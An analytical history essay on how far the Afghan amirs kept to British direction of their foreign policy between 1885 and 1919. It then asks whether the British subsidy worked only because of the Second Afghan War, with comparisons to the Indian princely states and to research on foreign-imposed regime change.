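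The harder disagreement is over who was responsible for the state that conquered the Hazaras. On Fuoli's account, the British helped to shape it, while on Tarzi's the amir designed it himself, from Islamic law and his own ambitions. The evidence better supports Tarzi on the state's design and Fuoli on its boundaries and resources. The British raised the subsidy by half in 1893, while the amir's troops were still putting down the last resistance, though they had not ordered the holy war of 1892.

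Relative to what each side gave up, the amir probably gained more. He gave up foreign relations that he had barely been able to conduct, and in return gained an army, recognised borders and a throne he could pass to his son. The British gained a buffer state at a modest price, but had to accept a ruler who would not admit their trains, telegraphs or officers. They also stopped him from expanding, as Kakar emphasises, so he could build his state only within borders they had helped to draw.

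Many of the amir's subjects suffered for what he and the British gained, and few people in Britain took much notice. In 1895 Wheeler saw a fair prospect of "peace, prosperity, and independence" for Afghanistan, thanks to the amir's ability and the statecraft of his protectors. His outline of the chapter on the revolts ends with "The Hazaras", "The Ameer's clemency" and "Afghanistan tranquil". In 1904 the British raised a regiment of pioneers at Quetta, largely from Hazaras who had settled there to escape the amir.

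## How far the amirs kept to British direction of their foreign policy, 1885–1919

Griffin's letter of 1880 promised Abdur Rahman British help against unprovoked aggression if he followed British advice on external relations "unreservedly". Neither side had to test these terms much until 1885, when a Russian attack on the Afghan border set off the first of several crises. In most of them the amir did roughly what the British wanted. This is weak evidence of British control, because an amir could follow British advice simply because it suited him, so the cases where he had good reason to refuse are more informative.

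### Panjdeh, 1885

Russia took over Merv in 1884 and became Afghanistan's neighbour in the north-west, where nobody had marked a border. Britain and Russia agreed to send commissioners to mark one. Sir Peter Lumsden's British party was in winter quarters by December, but the Russian commissioner kept delaying. Meanwhile, according to the official narrative in the Qatar Digital Library, Russian troops moved south along two rivers, and Afghan troops occupied Panjdeh, an oasis that both sides claimed.

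On 30 March 1885 the Russians attacked the Afghan force near Panjdeh and routed it, killing several hundred men. Lumsden's party, camped a few miles away, retreated at once. The amir was then visiting the new Viceroy, Lord Dufferin, at Rawalpindi in India. According to Roberts's memoir (APNA copy), Dufferin had invited him to discuss the defence and marking of his frontier, the strengthening of Herat and a railway to Quetta.

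Gladstone's government prepared for war. It called out the reserves, and at the end of April the Commons granted it an £11 million vote of credit (money outside the ordinary budget). About £6.5 million of this, more than sixty times the amir's annual subsidy, was for preparations against Russia, and the rest was for the Sudan.

The amir took the news more calmly. According to a paper summarised by the St Petersburg International Conference of Afghan Studies, he told Dufferin that he saw no better course than a peaceful settlement between Britain and Russia, and that defending the area would cost far more than it raised in taxes. Later he complained that British representatives had accepted what the Russians had done. In May The Times reported that he had issued a proclamation praising his soldiers' gallantry and stressing the value of the British alliance, but Hansard records that ministers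 told the Commons they had no information about its contents.

By September the two governments had agreed on a border that left Panjdeh to Russia and the Zulfikar pass, further west, to the amir. Their commissioners had put up pillars along most of it by June 1886. They could not complete the last stretch, to the Oxus, because the old agreement ended the line at a place called Khoja Saleh and they disagreed about where that was. The governments settled this stretch in 1887.

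Britain's guarantee survived, but nobody had fully tested it. The British could have argued either way about whether the attack was unprovoked, since the Afghans had moved into Panjdeh only shortly before. It was also unclear how much land the guarantee covered. The radical MP Henry Labouchere asked in the Commons whether Griffin's letter of June 1880 had said that Britain could not guarantee the amir's possession of Herat. According to Hansard, Cross asked for notice of the question.

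The amir probably cared more about the British preparations than about the oasis, because the preparations showed Russia that a move on Herat could mean war with Britain. He had accepted British advice about land he did not think worth fighting for. He steadily opposed the British when they wanted to station two or three officers on the new border to deal with disputes.

### The Durand agreement, 1893

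In 1893 the British asked the amir to give up territory he wanted to keep. Part of the request came from Russia. Twenty years earlier Britain and Russia had made the upper Oxus Afghanistan's north-eastern border, though they knew little about the area. They later learned that Shighnan and Roshan, which belonged to the amir's province of Badakhshan, lay on both banks, while most of Darwaz, which paid tribute to Bukhara, lay south of the river.

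The amir had occupied Shighnan in 1883, according to the chronology in Wheeler, and in 1892 Russian and Afghan soldiers fought at Somatash in the Pamirs. Russia now insisted on strict adherence to the old agreement. The Government of India decided to send its foreign secretary, Sir Mortimer Durand, to Kabul. The official narrative in Qatar Digital Library shows that his primary duty was to settle the Oxus question, ahead of the frontier with India, for which people now remember him.

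The quarrel over the Indian frontier had been growing for years. The British had annexed the Zhob valley in 1890 and tunnelled through the Khojak range to bring their railway to New Chaman. The amir's men had moved into Asmar, on the way to Chitral, and into Chageh, near the Persian border. According to a cable from Calcutta in the New Zealand Herald's *The Mission to the Ameer*, Lansdowne informed the amir in August 1892 that it would be "necessary" to meet Roberts, then Commander-in-Chief in India, that October. The amir did not want to receive a famous general with an escort while he was fighting the Hazaras, and he put off the meeting until Roberts had gone home. The Government of India also held up arms and ammunition that he was bringing through India, which hurt him because he had no other convenient route for them.

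Durand and the amir signed two agreements at Kabul on 12 November 1893. In the first, the amir agreed to give up everything he held north of the upper Oxus in exchange for the land to the south that he did not already hold. He withdrew in 1894, but Bukhara did not leave its part of Darwaz until October 1896.

In the second agreement they drew a line from Wakhan, in the far north-east, to the Persian border. The amir kept Asmar and received the Birmal valley. He gave up his claims to the rest of Waziristan and to Chageh, and promised not to interfere in Swat, Bajaur or Chitral. He also dropped his objection to the British base at New Chaman and, according to the text in Qatar Digital Library, handed over water rights he had bought nearby. In return the Government of India raised his subsidy from twelve lakhs of rupees a year to eighteen, stopped objecting to his arms imports and promised him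 a gift of weapons. Durand added a letter confirming that the guarantee of 1880 still held and would cover the land the amir gained on the Oxus.

The British wanted the amir to hold Wakhan, a narrow strip of mountain valleys, so that Russian territory would not touch India. From March 1897 they added half a lakh a year to his subsidy for governing it, according to Qatar Digital Library. This explains the half lakh in the later total of twenty and a half lakhs. By 1919 these extra payments had come to about eleven lakhs.

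Historians disagree about how freely the amir acted. Britt (2023), in *The Wall Around a House*, rejects Kakar's view that the British and Russians forced these borders on Afghanistan. He argues that the amir wanted fixed borders to hold off Russia, limit British influence and strengthen his own government, and that he used his position to get money from the British. The amir also kept religious and historical ties with the Pashtuns on the British side of the border, which Britt says gave him an influence among them that the British lacked. Britt is persuasive about what the amir gained, but he concedes that the amir did not get everything he thought was his. The amir also signed after the British had stopped his arms supply, so he was not choosing freely.

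The agreement sets no time limit on the line, so Afghan Eye (2021) is right to call the popular claim that it was to last for only 100 years "categorically wrong". Afghan Eye also calls another popular claim, that the amir sold the land for cash, misleading, since the British had held the Khyber, Kurram, Sibi and Pishin since 1879 and the amir already had a subsidy. This is less clear-cut. Durand and the amir described the extra six lakhs as a mark of British appreciation for the amir's friendly spirit, but they put the money in the same document as his concessions, and he probably would not have signed as readily without it.

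It is harder to know what the amir thought he had signed. Beattie describes the line as dividing a largely independent tribal region into British and Afghan spheres of influence. Farrell, in *Living with the Problem*, treats it as a boundary between two states, made more precise by a treaty and scientific survey. The agreement partly supports both views. It provided for commissioners to mark the line on the ground, as they would a border, and they marked nearly all of it by 1896. But each side mostly promised not to interfere on the other side of the line, and Farrell himself explains that the British never governed the tribes next to it as they governed the plains of the Punjab.

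The amir had a detailed map before he signed. According to the Qatar Digital Library, he also specially requested that British officers mark the Waziristan section, so he must have known roughly where the line ran. He may still have believed that he was only promising to leave the tribes beyond it alone, not accepting them as British subjects. Afghan governments have since tended to call the line the product of an unequal treaty.

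Whatever Abdur Rahman believed about the tribes, he came closest to obeying Britain when he gave up the north bank of the Oxus because Russia demanded it and Britain told him to.

### The treaty of 1905

Abdur Rahman's death in October 1901 gave both sides a chance to improve their terms. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Treaty of 1905* explains that Habibullah wanted to keep the arrangement but make it an agreement between states. The British wanted to keep making a new bargain with each amir, and to tighten the parts that kept him from dealing with Russia. Russia had asked in 1900 for direct contact with Afghan officials on local matters, which made British officials nervous.

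Curzon's government let the subsidy fall into arrears and held up a consignment of arms, much as Lansdowne's had done before 1893. This time the pressure did not work. Habibullah would not go to India to negotiate, and in late 1904 the British sent Louis Dane, who held Durand's old post, to Kabul. At the same time, Habibullah sent his sixteen-year-old son Inayatullah to call on Curzon at Calcutta.

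Dane reached Kabul on 12 December with instructions to amend the old terms. After three months of talks, he received authority to accept Habibullah's terms instead. Dane's superiors could have threatened the amir, but the government told the Lords that Dane had not gone to hold "a pistol to the head of the Amir" (Hansard). The cabinet wanted no new commitments beyond the frontier. Russia was also losing a war with Japan, and Newton thought it highly probable that the Afghans now believed they had a fair chance of beating the Russians. If Habibullah believed this, he had less reason to make further concessions for British protection.

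Dane and Habibullah signed a treaty on 21 March 1905. The text, which Tolafghan reproduces, gives Habibullah the title "Independent King of the State of Afghanistan". In it he declares that he has acted, is acting and "will act upon the same agreement" with regard to his father's engagements. Curzon was bitterly disappointed by the treaty, under which Habibullah received the arrears of his subsidy and could again import arms without restriction.

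Encyclopaedia Iranica concludes that Habibullah had turned the old letters into a treaty between nations, but Lansdowne told the Lords that the contract was "personal and not dynastic". Lansdowne seems right about the wording, since Habibullah made the promise in his own name and not for his successors. His new title did not give him control of his foreign relations. Lord Bath, speaking for the government, treated it as a courtesy that any ruler independent in his internal affairs could claim. Afghans had more reason to take the word "independent" seriously, and in 1919 Amanullah used it in a much wider sense.

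Habibullah had wanted British guidance of his foreign relations to continue, so his agreement to it was hardly a concession.

### The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907

Britain's relations with Habibullah were very good at the start of 1907. He toured India from January to March with a suite of 1,100, and received a 31-gun salute and a telegram in which King Edward VII addressed him as "His Majesty". According to Qatar Digital Library, no British monarch had called an amir that before. That August, Britain and Russia signed a convention on Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet without consulting him.

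Russia recognised that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence. It agreed to conduct all its political relations with Afghanistan through Britain and to send no agents there. Britain undertook not to annex or occupy any part of the country, or interfere in its administration, as long as the amir kept his engagements under the treaty of 1905. Russian and Afghan border officials could settle local, non-political questions directly. Russian traders were to have the same opportunities in Afghanistan as British and Indian ones. Under the last of the five articles on Afghanistan, in the text held by Qatar Digital Library, none of this would come into force until Britain notified Russia of the amir's consent.

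On paper, the Convention gave Habibullah much of what his father had wanted, since Russia promised to keep out of Afghanistan. But it also divided Persia, his western neighbour, into British and Russian spheres, which Encyclopaedia Iranica reports he intensely disliked. He also had grounds for suspicion because Britain's promise not to occupy his country depended on his good behaviour, and the two powers had granted Russian traders equal treatment in his markets without asking him.

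British ministers waited for the amir's answer. In April 1908 an MP asked whether he had assented, and John Morley, the Secretary of State for India, replied that he had not (Hansard, 1908). Two weeks later another MP asked whether the Afghan articles had any validity without the amir's consent, and why the Convention did not call him "His Majesty" as the 1905 treaty had. The minister referred the MP to the earlier answer (Hansard, 1908).

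Habibullah never consented to the articles, but Britain and Russia decided not to press him and behaved largely as though they were in force. On a strict reading, he had broken the promise he had inherited and renewed, because he had refused British advice on the most important foreign question of his reign. The British went on paying him anyway. Britain and Russia still settled Afghanistan's position between themselves, much as they had in 1873.

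The two governments could still cooperate on small matters. In 1909, at Habibullah's suggestion, they set up a joint commission to settle claims between their subjects on the frontier. The commissioners cancelled most of the claims against each other and found that the Government of India owed the Afghans 2,685 rupees, which it paid, according to the Qatar Digital Library.

### The German and Turkish mission, 1915–16

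Britain wanted Habibullah only to stay out of the First World War. He declared his neutrality at a durbar in August 1914. His position became much harder to defend in November, when the Ottoman sultan, whom many Afghans saw as leader of the Islamic world, proclaimed a holy war against Britain and Russia.

Two groups with little else in common wanted to join the war. Beattie describes one as modernisers, among them Habibullah's third son, Amanullah, and the newspaper editor Mahmud Tarzi. The other, more conservative group followed the amir's brother Nasrullah, who had links with mullahs along the Indian frontier and encouraged them to stir up raids. Others favoured neutrality, including Nadir Khan, the army's commander-in-chief, and Abdur Rahman's widow Bibi Halima. Habibullah reasoned that if he joined the war, Britain and Russia would attack him together and he could not resist them both.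 He may also have hoped that Britain would reward his neutrality with full independence.

A German mission led by the diplomat Werner Otto von Hentig and the army officer Oskar von Niedermayer reached Kabul on 2 October 1915, after crossing the Persian desert and evading British and Russian patrols. They brought a Turkish officer, two Indian nationalists and several Afridis (Pashtuns from the Khyber region). Most of the Afridis had deserted from the British Indian Army on the Western Front. Habibullah kept the mission waiting for an audience until 26 October.

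Lytton invaded Afghanistan when Sher Ali received a Russian mission in 1878, but when Habibullah received a German one in 1915, the British sent him a letter of thanks from George V and raised his subsidy by two lakhs of rupees a year. The official narrative describes the money as a token of appreciation for the amir's attitude during the war, but Beattie's dates suggest that it was also an inducement, because news of the increase reached Kabul in early October, weeks before Habibullah met the Germans. The British had strong reasons to be gentle, as they had fewer than 15,000 British troops left in India at one point that year.

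Hentig and Niedermayer offered Habibullah troops, weapons and a personal gift of £10 million in gold. He knew they could not deliver an army, and he stalled. The British had intercepted letters in which members of the mission discussed going to extremes and bringing about a coup, and the Viceroy helped to make Habibullah suspicious of his guests by sending him a translation.

In January 1916 the amir and the Germans drew up a draft treaty of friendship, which by most accounts he signed. On the 25th he sent envoys towards the German legation in Tehran to continue the negotiations. The next day he told the British agent privately that he would stay neutral, and on the 29th he announced this at a public durbar. A Russian victory over the Ottomans at Erzurum in February made it almost impossible for Turkish troops to reach him. He then recalled the envoys, and that spring he told the Germans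 that he would need 20,000 soldiers before he could declare war. The Germans left Kabul on 21 May.

Negotiating a treaty with Germany plainly breached the amir's engagements. It is uncertain whether he negotiated sincerely. He later told the British agent that he had nearly accepted the German offers early in 1916. That may have been true, but he also had reason to make the British think he had almost given up his neutrality, since they would then pay more for it.

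Habibullah certainly used the situation to get money. He asked the British to send him 44 lakhs of the subsidy accumulated in his account in India, and they did. In April 1916 Lord Chelmsford, the new Viceroy, promised him another 44 lakhs, more than two years' subsidy, at the end of the war if he remained neutral. Habibullah did have heavy expenses. He had brought hundreds of mullahs and local leaders to Kabul that winter to watch them and persuade them that neutrality was compatible with Islam, and he was paying for their board and giving them presents.

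Beattie cites an estimate that if the amir had joined the war, Britain would have had to move three or four divisions from the Western Front. Two extra lakhs a year was a tiny price for avoiding that. But the amir would probably have stayed out even without a subsidy, because he had British and Russian territory on either side and no German army within reach.

### The end of British control, 1917–19

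The Russian revolution of 1917 weakened Habibullah's case for neutrality. He had told his critics that joining the war would bring a Russian attack, but Russia no longer had an army in Central Asia strong enough to make one. The revolution also removed much of the value of the British guarantee, which had always been mainly a promise to defend the amir against Russia. In March 1918 Germany and the new Bolshevik government described Persia and Afghanistan as "free and independent States" in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. Afghan nationalists took this as the first international recognition of their independence. They also noticed that both the Bolsheviks and President Wilson were talking about national self-determination.

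Habibullah asked Britain for more money and weapons to meet any new threat from the north. The War Cabinet's Eastern Committee discussed his request for munitions in 1918. Lord Robert Cecil doubted whether it was wise to refuse outright. General Smuts replied that the draft answer allowed for further requests, according to the minutes in the Qatar Digital Library. The amir received neither the money nor the weapons. In July a student shot at him as he drove through the Kabul bazaar.

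In 1916 Habibullah asked for a seat at the peace conference. Chelmsford told him that only the warring countries would attend, but promised that nobody there would agree to anything affecting Afghan interests. On 2 February 1919 the amir asked that the conference recognize in writing Afghanistan's "absolute liberty, freedom of action, and perpetual independence". Chelmsford was inclined to be generous, but Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, instructed him to repeat that only warring countries could take part. Habibullah had kept his country out of the war against the wishes of much of his court, and had received only money in return.

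An assassin shot him in his tent on the night of 19 February, during a hunting trip. Beattie thinks he would almost certainly have kept his throne if the British had rewarded him with independence. That seems too confident, because nobody has established who ordered the murder, and Encyclopaedia Iranica leaves open whether it arose from a tribal grudge or a family intrigue. He had also survived earlier attempts, which suggests that some people wanted him dead whatever the British replied.

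Nasrullah proclaimed himself amir at Jalalabad. Amanullah, who held Kabul with its treasury and garrison, promised the soldiers more pay and had Nasrullah, his uncle, arrested. One of Amanullah's first acts was to proclaim Afghanistan independent in external as well as internal affairs. He sent messengers to tell Russia, Turkey, Bukhara and Khiva, and wrote to the Viceroy on 3 March on behalf of "our independent and free government of Afghanistan".

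Amanullah was not yet secure. In April a court at Kabul convicted Nasrullah of instigating the murder, but the army and the public doubted the verdict. The official narrative in Qatar Digital Library connects Amanullah's decision to fight the British with these difficulties at home, whereas Beattie stresses his wish to force them to recognise Afghan independence. A war for independence served both purposes, and the timing was good. According to King's Collections' *The Third Afghan War (1919)*, many Indian soldiers were still in Europe, waiting to go home.

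Afghan troops crossed the frontier at the start of May. The British drove them back in the Khyber and occupied Dakka, on the Afghan side. British aircraft bombed Jalalabad and, on 24 May, Kabul. Nadir Khan did better further south, where he besieged the post at Thal until 1 June. The British also lost control of part of their own frontier when the Khyber Rifles, a force they had raised among the local tribes, became too unreliable to use, and most of the militiamen in Waziristan deserted. Amanullah had already written to suggest an armistice, calling the war a misunderstanding. The armistice took effect on 3 June.

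The two sides signed a peace treaty at Rawalpindi on 8 August 1919. The British ended the subsidy, kept all the arrears and withdrew the amir's right to import arms through India. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Treaty of 1921* adds that they confiscated the money they had granted for Afghan neutrality in the First World War. Amanullah accepted the same frontier with India as his father had. The treaty's title named the "Independent Afghan Government", but Britain did not explicitly give up control of Afghan foreign policy in any of the articles.

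The Afghan delegates wanted something clearer, so Sir Hamilton Grant, the chief British negotiator, gave them a letter assuring them that the treaty did not interfere with "the complete liberty of Afghanistan in internal or external matters" (copy in Qatar Digital Library). Britain thereby gave up the claim to control Afghan foreign policy that it had made in Griffin's letter.

Habibullah's murder explains why there was a war in 1919, but not why British control ended, since he had already asked for independence less than three weeks before he died. If he had lived, he would have had to keep asking or risk being overthrown by people who would. Tarzi's newspaper had argued for independence for years, and the First World War had shown Afghans that Germany and Turkey were willing to deal with them directly.

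Britain gave up control in 1919 even though it had had the better of the fighting and Amanullah had asked for the truce. It had wanted control chiefly to keep Russia out of Kabul, and this had become less useful by that summer, when the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war. Britain also had a tired army, an unreliable frontier and no wish to occupy Afghanistan a third time. It ended the subsidy at the same time, which saved twenty and a half lakhs a year. *The Afghan Treaty*, a comment in the Indian newspaper The Tribune on the later treaty between the two countries, called British control and the subsidy the amir's "only two marks of inferiority".

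### Obedience and shared interest

The table separates what Britain wanted on each occasion from what the amir wanted.

| Year | What Britain wanted | Did the amir want it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | A negotiated border, without Panjdeh | Mostly | He accepted it |
| 1885–87 | British officers on the new border | No | He refused |
| 1893 | Withdrawal from the north bank of the Oxus | No | He withdrew, in exchange for other land |
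| 1893 | An end to his claims in the tribal areas | Only in part | He signed, after a stoppage of arms and for more money |
| 1905 | Renewal of British guidance of foreign policy | Yes | He renewed it |
| 1905 | Tighter terms than his father's | No | Britain dropped them |
| 1907–08 | His consent to the Convention | No | He withheld it |
| 1915–16 | Neutrality | Yes | He stayed neutral, but negotiated with Germany |
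| 1919 | Continued control | No | Amanullah rejected it and Britain gave it up |

On this count, the British only once got an amir to act against his wishes, in 1893. They did so by stopping his arms supplies, raising his subsidy by half and offering him land in exchange for what he lost. Curzon also used arms and money to put pressure on Habibullah, but he offered nothing new and failed.

The tally may understate British influence, because it includes only the occasions when Britain asked for something. No amir between 1880 and 1919 offered Russia an alliance or let Russian agents settle at Kabul. Fear of losing the subsidy or of another invasion may have kept some of them from considering either step. But Abdur Rahman had lived among the Russians for eleven years and watched them absorb the states to his north, so he had reason to keep them at a distance even without British advice.

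## Whether the subsidy worked because of the war

The Government of India invaded Afghanistan first and paid the amir afterwards. Supporters of the subsidy liked to compare it with the price of a garrison, as if the government had chosen one instead of the other. Abdur Rahman accepted Griffin's terms in July 1880, while two British field armies were at Kabul. By the time regular payments began in 1883, Sher Ali had fled and died, Yaqub was in exile in India, and Roberts had beaten Ayub outside Kandahar.

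The subsidy may have worked only because of the war. Sher Ali had taken British money and arms in peacetime, and that arrangement had broken down by the time a Russian general came to Kabul. But the war also gave Britain two other clients, Yaqub and the Wali of Kandahar, and neither stayed in power for a year.

### What the invasion changed

Before the war, Sher Ali did not badly need British money. British newswriters reported in 1877 that he had turned much of his revenue into gold, kept it in a private treasury and spent heavily on his soldiers and on an arsenal that ran on steam and water power. These reports, which Fuoli quotes, may exaggerate, because Lytton was already inclined to see the amir as a danger when they reached him. But they fit Sher Ali's decision to leave £100,000 of British money uncollected at Peshawar.

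By May 1880 that wealth and most of that army were gone. In a passage that Fuoli also quotes, Roberts wrote that Afghanistan was "but a wreck of her former self", and he thought it had practically ceased to threaten India. The next amir would need money and rifles, and he could easily import rifles only through India. The invasion thus created much of the need that the subsidy met.

The war also opened the throne to Abdur Rahman, whom the Russians urged to go home only after the British had deported Yaqub. Because it had invaded, the Government of India had Afghan territory to offer him as well as money. It gave him Kandahar in 1881 and, according to the official narrative in the Qatar Digital Library, had already let him take the district of Khost at his request.

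The British also held Abdur Rahman's cousins in India, first Yaqub and later Ayub as well, and could in principle have sent either of them back. Abdur Rahman was surely aware of this. The British knew that keeping a rival on a pension could be useful. Toriya found in the Peshawar archives that they supported the Khan of Lalpura's brother in India to stop him from replacing the Khan.

The war did less to improve Britain's ability to invade. The British kept the Khyber and Michni passes, Pishin and Sibi, but they had occupied much of the country by January 1879 without holding any of these places beforehand. The fighting showed that they were willing to invade but could not govern what they took, so an amir could reasonably fear a punitive expedition more than a permanent conquest.

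### If Lytton had not invaded

Britain had offered a similar bargain before the war. Hartington thought the pledge to Abdur Rahman was in substance the one Northbrook had offered Sher Ali in 1873. Sher Ali wanted more, including support for his chosen heir, and within a few years London wanted more too, including British officers inside Afghanistan. The war changed British terms as well as Afghan circumstances, since the Government of India stopped asking for a European at Kabul after Cavagnari's murder.

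If Lytton had waited in the autumn of 1878, Sher Ali would have had only a draft agreement that Russia was not prepared to back with troops. He might well have turned back to Britain for protection. But his heir had died in August, and the 1877 reports described a plot among his officers and predicted trouble within his family when the amir died. Abdur Rahman was in Samarkand, and at least one Russian general wanted to pay him to cross the border. Britain could have faced another succession war, this time with a Russian-backed candidate.

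Britain therefore had options other than fighting a war or getting the 1880 settlement without one. The peace after 1880 is weak evidence about whether the subsidy worked because of the war. The two governments also fought no war between 1842 and 1878, although Dost Mohammad sent horsemen to help the Sikhs against the British in 1849. That earlier peace lasted 36 years, almost as long as the 39 years after 1880, and for most of it Britain paid the amir nothing. Both periods followed a British invasion and withdrawal, so either Afghan fear or the withdrawal could explain the peace.

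If the subsidy succeeded because of the war, the cost of the war should be counted with it. Military operations cost £15.5 million and the subsidy about £4 million, an average of half a million pounds a year between 1880 and 1919. Including the war weakens the claim that Britain controlled Afghan foreign policy cheaply, and makes Northbrook's patience with Sher Ali look like better value. It does not strengthen the case for occupation, because a garrison at Kandahar would have followed the same war, at the same initial cost.

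### Five rulers compared

The table compares the four rulers whom Britain paid or promised to pay after the invasion with Sher Ali, whom Britain tried to influence beforehand. Sher Ali is an imperfect comparison because the British had already used force against his family, deposing his father in 1839.

| Ruler | British money | British officer beside him | British garrison | Own armed following | How long it lasted |
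|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sher Ali, from 1869 | Occasional gifts of cash and arms | None; an Indian agent | None | Large regular army | Nine years, until the invasion |
| Yaqub Khan | Six lakhs a year promised | Resident at Kabul | Escort at Kabul; troops at Kandahar | Regiments he could not pay | 100 days from treaty to mutiny |
| The Wali of Kandahar | Subsidy and weapons | Political officer | Yes | About 6,500 men, raised with British help | About two months from installation to mutiny |
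| Abdur Rahman | Large gifts, then 12 and later 18½ lakhs a year | None; an Indian agent | None after April 1881 | Northern regiments, before any British offer | 21 years, until he died |
| Habibullah | 18½ and later 20½ lakhs a year, with arrears until 1905 | None; an Indian agent | None | His father's standing army | 17 years, until his murder |

Five cases can rule out explanations more easily than they can prove them. Invasion alone did not produce a stable client, since Yaqub and the Wali both lost power. Having his own army and no British resident was not enough to secure a ruler either, because Sher Ali had both and lost his throne when Britain demanded more.

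The other differences between the rulers occurred together. Yaqub and the Wali each had a British officer at hand, British troops in the country and soldiers who would not obey them. Abdur Rahman and Habibullah had none of these for most of their reigns. Nobody can tell from the table alone which difference mattered. Some of the differences also caused others. The Wali asked for a garrison because he was weak, and the garrison gave his subjects another reason to despise him. The cases also influenced one another. Abdur Rahman got easier terms because Cavagnari had died under Yaqub's protection, and Habibullah inherited the state his father had built.

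Yaqub's regiments mutinied over pay, and probably would have even if Cavagnari, the British resident, had not been in Kabul. His presence gave them someone else to demand the money from, and turned a mutiny against the amir into a war with Britain.

At Kandahar the British undermined their chosen ruler before they had installed him. While he was still governor, his British supervisor told him to regard the Government of India as standing "in the same position as did the Amir" and to account to it for his revenue. Village headmen in Shorawak, south of the city, refused to pay their revenue to the district governor he had just appointed and appealed to a British captain at Quetta. Fuoli notes that the British backed the district governor, but the headmen had learned that they could appeal to someone above their ruler. The governor of another district begged the British general not to humble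 him in front of the local chiefs.

### Other explanations

Abdur Rahman was an unusually able politician, and a less skilful man might not have survived 1881, but his ability does not explain all 39 years of the arrangement. Sher Ali had built a comparable army with little help, and his relations with Britain still broke down. Habibullah never had to fight for the throne, and he kept the arrangement going for 17 years.

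Russia's conduct probably mattered more. In 1873 Russia had agreed that Afghanistan lay in the British sphere, and its breach of that agreement in 1878 led to war. After 1880 it took Panjdeh and pressed for direct contact on local matters, but it did not send another mission like Stolietov's or openly bid for the amir's loyalty. Russia had its own reasons for this restraint, including the risk of a wider war with Britain, so the subsidy did little to produce it. But the amirs valued British protection because they feared Russia. When Russian power in Central Asia collapsed after 1917, the arrangement ended within two years.

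The evidence that the amirs complied because they feared another invasion is mixed. Habibullah stayed out of the First World War partly because he expected Britain and Russia to attack him together if he joined. But fear of invasion did not make him accept tighter terms in 1905 or consent to the Convention of 1907, and it did not stop Amanullah from attacking in 1919. Britain could credibly threaten to invade only over something worth a war. It got its one clear concession from a reluctant amir, in 1893, mainly by holding up his weapons shipments and raising his subsidy.

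The remaining possible explanation is that Britain asked little of Abdur Rahman. Yaqub also gave up control of his foreign relations, but the treaty text in the Qatar Digital Library made his subsidy of six lakhs depend on much else, including the safety of a British resident. Abdur Rahman's promise had almost no effects that his subjects could see. The absence of a British resident was the most visible part of Britain's restraint, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other modest demands, because no amir in these years had a resident and otherwise modest demands.

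### The Indian princes

British residents were normal at the courts of Indian princes, and many of those princes' families kept their thrones for generations, so having a British officer at court did not by itself bring down a ruler.

Michael Fisher's *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) shows how the East India Company's system of residents grew between 1764 and 1858. Residents started as diplomats, but the Company then made the princes conduct their dealings with one another, and with outsiders, through them. Once the Company controlled the princes' foreign relations, its officers were well placed to influence their ministers, successions and spending. British officials later called this authority paramountcy and deliberately never defined its limits, which left them free to intervene whenever they judged a state unstable.

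Under the usual treaty, known as a subsidiary alliance, the client prince paid his patron, the Company, for troops who protected him and could also depose him. General Stewart had this model in mind for Kandahar in 1880, and called the planned territory a "Princely State". The Wali was to keep an army "limited in numbers and at the disposal of the Government of India" and eventually pay for the British garrison out of his own revenue. Stewart wanted to station the British troops a little way from the city, as at Secunderabad outside Hyderabad, so that the Wali would look independent. Fuoli gives these details and sees Kandahar as an attempt to extend the princely system across the mountains.

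After the early nineteenth century, a prince in the middle of India who disliked his British resident could turn to no other power for help. British territory surrounded most of the princely states, and British troops were close by. Kabul, by contrast, lay beyond the passes, with a Russian governor-general to the north. The Government of India could not easily protect a resident there, and it had few other means of influence if the amir ignored him.

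The Indian record also explains why Abdur Rahman insisted on keeping British officers out. The ruler of Awadh had accepted a resident and Company troops, and over several decades his family lost first territory and then, in 1856, the throne. The Company justified the annexation by citing misgovernment, and Awadh became a centre of the 1857 rebellion. Abdur Rahman gave up only control of his foreign relations, which was also the first thing the Indian princes had conceded. By refusing a resident, he made it much harder for the British to take more.

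*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, finds a similar progression on a far smaller scale. The groups ruled through chiefs where the chiefs had more power over the villagers than the groups did. Over time the groups began collecting taxes and settling disputes themselves, and the chiefs helped by making them respectable. The study suggests that rulers use indirect rule temporarily, while they lack knowledge or legitimacy, and end it when they have learned enough to replace the local elite. British rule over the princes partly followed that path. In Afghanistan the arrangement ended in independence, and one plausible reason is that, after Roberts had to abandon the start he had made at Kabul, the British had no one inside the country learning to do the amir's job.

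### Wider research

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, John Gerring and colleagues (2011) argued that the more centralised a subordinate country already is, the more likely a dominant power is to rule through its existing government. They tested this on colonial empires and modern states. The reasoning fits the British in 1880. With no working government at Kabul, Roberts had to create one, and the British could leave only when they found a man with regiments of his own. But the results concern which form of rule a power chooses, and do not show that indirect rule works better where a power chooses it.

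Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) comes closer to the Afghan question. It covers 120 cases between 1816 and 2008 in which foreign powers overthrew a government. Using statistics and case studies, Downes found that these interventions made civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely. The results were worst when the intervener replaced one leader with another without building new institutions or restoring an old regime. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, a review of the book by the campaign group World BEYOND War, counts Afghanistan six times on his list as a target and Britain 16 times as an intervener.

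Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) summarises Downes's two reasons for the failures. An invasion can break up the defeated army and scatter armed men across the country, where they become insurgents. The new ruler also has to satisfy both his foreign patron and his own people, who want different things. Yaqub and the Wali fit the second problem almost exactly, and the rising of December 1879 looks like an example of the first.

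Abdur Rahman fits Downes's argument less well. He ruled for 21 years and died on the throne. The civil wars that Downes would predict did happen, against Ayub, the Ghilzais, his cousin Ishaq and the Hazaras, but Abdur Rahman won them. It is also debatable whether Britain imposed him, since he held nearly all of the north before Griffin made him an offer. If successful clients tend to be men who could have taken power anyway, a patron gains less by choosing them than it seems to.

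The statistics have a weakness that applies here too. Powers tend to overthrow governments in countries that are already unstable, so some of the later trouble would have come regardless. Downes tried to allow for this by holding other factors constant, but James Lee Ray, who reviewed the book, thought Downes should have chosen those factors more selectively. They should not include anything the invasion itself changes. For example, if an invasion breaks a country's army, comparing that country only with others whose armies are equally broken would hide part of the damage the invasion did.

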